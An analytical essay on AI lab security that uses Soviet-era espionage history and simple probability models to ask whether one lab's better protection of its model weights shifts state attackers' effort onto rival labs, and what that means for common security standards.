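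The work of these bodies overlapped. The KGB and the GRU both acquired documents on the fire-control radars of American fighters, and several agencies could share the credit for filling one request. They also had different strengths. The GRU filled about ten times as many requests as the KGB for the communications equipment industry. East European officers may have had more success than the Soviets in acquiring priority defence technology in the United States, partly because people saw them as less of a threat.

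One lab's improvement may do little against a state that works like this. Suppose the state attacks five labs at once, any of the five models would satisfy it, and each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. It then has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one model. If lab A halves its risk to 5 per cent, the state's overall chance falls only to 38 per cent, even if the state shifts no effort to the other labs. If all five labs halve their risk, it falls to 23 per cent. If only two labs' models are good enough, as the August scores suggested for general-purpose work, the state starts at 19 per cent and A's improvement lowers that to 14.5 per cent.

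Few states could run five of the most demanding kind of operation at the same time, and even the most capable states rarely run one. But they might not need that level of effort. The speaker in *Security*, a talk given around the time of OpenAI's o3 model about protecting data centres and model weights, thought that frontier labs weren't protected against a state that made them a priority target.

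*Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that AI would become the top priority of every intelligence agency, and that agencies would then do whatever it took to get into the labs. If that happened, there would be little displacement, because every lab worth attacking would already face as much effort as the agencies could usefully apply. Public reporting doesn't suggest that agencies have gone this far. Infosecurity Magazine still describes the main aim of Chinese state hackers as long-term access to rival countries' government and infrastructure networks. Those targets take up skilled teams' time that could otherwise go to attacking AI labs.

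### States with and without their own labs

China's frontier developers can use stolen training methods as well as weights, and they know what they lack. Xu's case shows how that knowledge can narrow an intelligence officer's assignment. Before a foreign engineer's visit, Chinese aviation experts met Xu to discuss the technology they wanted, and afterwards they judged what he had obtained and whether to ask for more. If Chinese AI developers advise intelligence officers in the same way, the officers will get more requests for particular skills and secrets than for just any frontier model.

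Lohn gives another reason to expect fewer open assignments from Beijing. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China wants cheap models that spread widely and doesn't want to depend on foreign technology. China's priorities may be changing, now that Alibaba has withheld a flagship model's weights and Beijing is considering export limits. If China is starting to guard its best models, it presumably values being at the frontier more than it did.

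A training method is of limited use to a state with no frontier developer, so such a state mostly wants a finished model. It may have no specialists who can tell whether Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's at a particular job. It also probably has few teams capable of stealing weights, so it can't attack a second lab without neglecting the first. It is therefore more likely than a state with its own frontier developer to switch labs if its first target is well defended. *Situational Awareness* warns about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The last three probably fit this description better than China does, though Russia has large intelligence services and could presumably attack more than one lab at a time.

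A state with no suitable chips cannot use any lab's weights unless it can rent or borrow the hardware. It could still use a stolen list of software flaws, so its only sensible attack might be on a particular company, for something other than the model.

### How much effort moves

Suppose lab A improves its security. The share of the effort previously aimed at A that arrives as extra effort at other labs is roughly

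a × w × (1 − b)

Here a is the share of the effort that comes from attackers whose orders let them choose the lab, and w is the chance that another lab passes the value test and is now a better target than A. Of the effort that could usefully go to the other lab, b is the share that lab would have faced anyway, for instance because a second intelligence service was already assigned to it.

No public data exist for any of the three, so the values here are invented. Let a be 0.6, w 0.75 and b 0.5. Of every 100 weeks of work that attackers had aimed at A, 40 come from attackers ordered to target A. For 15 of the other 60, the attackers have no better target. The remaining 45 weeks could go to other labs, but those labs would have faced half of them anyway. The extra effort at other labs is therefore 22.5 weeks, or 0.225 of the original total.

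| What changes | a | w | b | Share that moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Few orders leave a choice | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Most orders leave a choice | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Other labs are seldom worth attacking | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Another lab is always worth attacking | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Other labs would have faced none of the effort | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |
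| Other labs would have faced nearly all of it | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

Over these ranges, b has the largest effect. It is also hard to observe, because a lab that detects an intruder usually can't tell whether the same state would have attacked it anyway.

The evidence on w is slightly better. On Epoch's August scores, Anthropic's weights were a good substitute for OpenAI's at general-purpose work and Google's were a poor one. If OpenAI alone had halved an attacker's chance of success, w would have been close to 1, provided a theft from Anthropic was worth attempting. If Anthropic had halved it too, attackers would have had little reason to move to Google, and w would have been close to 0. How much effort moves can therefore depend on whether the one or two closest rivals improve their security at the same time.

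The three values also vary together from state to state, which makes a single average unreliable. Suppose 80 per cent of the effort comes from a large state with its own labs and several services (a = 0.4, w = 0.5, b = 0.8), and 20 per cent from a smaller state with neither (a = 0.8, w = 0.9, b = 0.2). For the large state 4 per cent of the effort moves, and for the smaller one 58 per cent. Overall, about 15 per cent of the effort moves, most of it from the smaller state. Averaging the inputs before multiplying them would give only 9 per cent.

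The estimate measures effort, not thefts. A week of work is more likely to succeed at a poorly protected lab than at a well-protected one, so even a small shift of effort toward poorly protected labs can do a lot of damage.

### Effort that stops, waits or takes another route

In the starting example, the team could have spent 15 of the 100 weeks on another lab but had no good target there. If even A is no longer worth attacking, the state may drop the project and give the team other work. A state with a Soviet-style list of requests would have thousands of others to choose from, few of them about AI, so the next victim might be an engine maker or a government department.

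A unit assigned to target one company may also wait, keeping whatever access it has and trying again when the lab moves offices, changes suppliers or releases a new model. To the lab, this looks like a successful defense, because a waiting attacker would be hard to distinguish from one who had given up or moved to a rival.

Other attackers will look for the same capability by a different route. Lohn describes cyber operations as one of many tools China uses. Chinese programmes have recruited researchers with offers of money and support, the authorities have pressured others to return, and smugglers have brought in export-controlled chips worth billions of dollars. Chinese companies can also copy from American models by asking them questions. Better security for weights makes all of these routes more attractive, but the effect would be hard to detect because China was already using them.

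Between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, the number of American universities on Soviet collection lists rose from about 20 to more than 60. The Soviets may have been moving to easier targets, since the U.S. Department of Defense says that Moscow regarded defence contractors as difficult ones. But the number of requests was also growing by about 15 per cent a year, which would more than double it in six years, so a longer list could account for much of the increase. The Department also suggests that the Soviets may simply have thought well of American research.

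### Whether the least secure lab sets the risk for all

When a state attacker wants any frontier model, its chance of success depends almost entirely on the least secure of the leading labs, because it can choose the easiest target. Suppose five labs have equally good models, and theft would succeed 30 per cent of the time at one of them and 5 per cent of the time at each of the others. A state that can make only one attempt will choose the weak lab and have a 30 per cent chance of getting a frontier model. Better security at the other four would not reduce that chance.

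A state that attacks all five labs at once has a 43 per cent chance of success, so the weak lab no longer accounts for the whole risk, though it still accounts for most of it. Bringing that lab up to the others' standard would cut the figure to 23 per cent, while making one of the stronger labs completely secure would cut it only to 40 per cent.

The claim also applies only to labs whose weights are worth stealing. Poor security at SpaceXAI in August would have given an attacker little of value for general-purpose work, except perhaps some algorithmic secrets.

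When an attacker is assigned to steal a model with a particular skill, the lab that matters is the least secure one whose model has that skill. Four labs might have it, or only one, and the number can grow within weeks when a rival releases a new model. A government worried about one dangerous skill would need to know which labs had it, including in unreleased models. Requiring every lab to meet the same security standard would be simpler, but it could mean spending a lot of money on labs that this kind of attacker would ignore.

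*Situational Awareness* calls lab security a tragedy of the commons. A lab that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown for the sake of security may lose ground to its competitors, even though the country would be better off if every lab did the same. Attackers who will accept any frontier model create a different problem, displacement. A lab can protect itself from them by being somewhat harder to rob than its nearest rival, so it may have a good commercial reason to invest in security, but part of the effect is to increase the rival's risk. Common standards would deal with both problems, because no lab would fall behind by complying and attackers would have less reason to switch targets.

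The weakest-lab claim fails when attackers are assigned one company, because they can't switch to a rival. If a state wants to know which software flaws Anthropic has found, Meta's security makes no difference, and Anthropic gets the full benefit of its own precautions. But attackers can still target other organisations that hold Anthropic's material. In its 1985 report, the Pentagon noted that American defence technology had become easier to find abroad, because contractors shared it with subsidiaries and foreign partners, and Soviet bloc services could look for it in many countries. For an AI lab, the equivalent targets include the companies that host its models and those that supply its training data.
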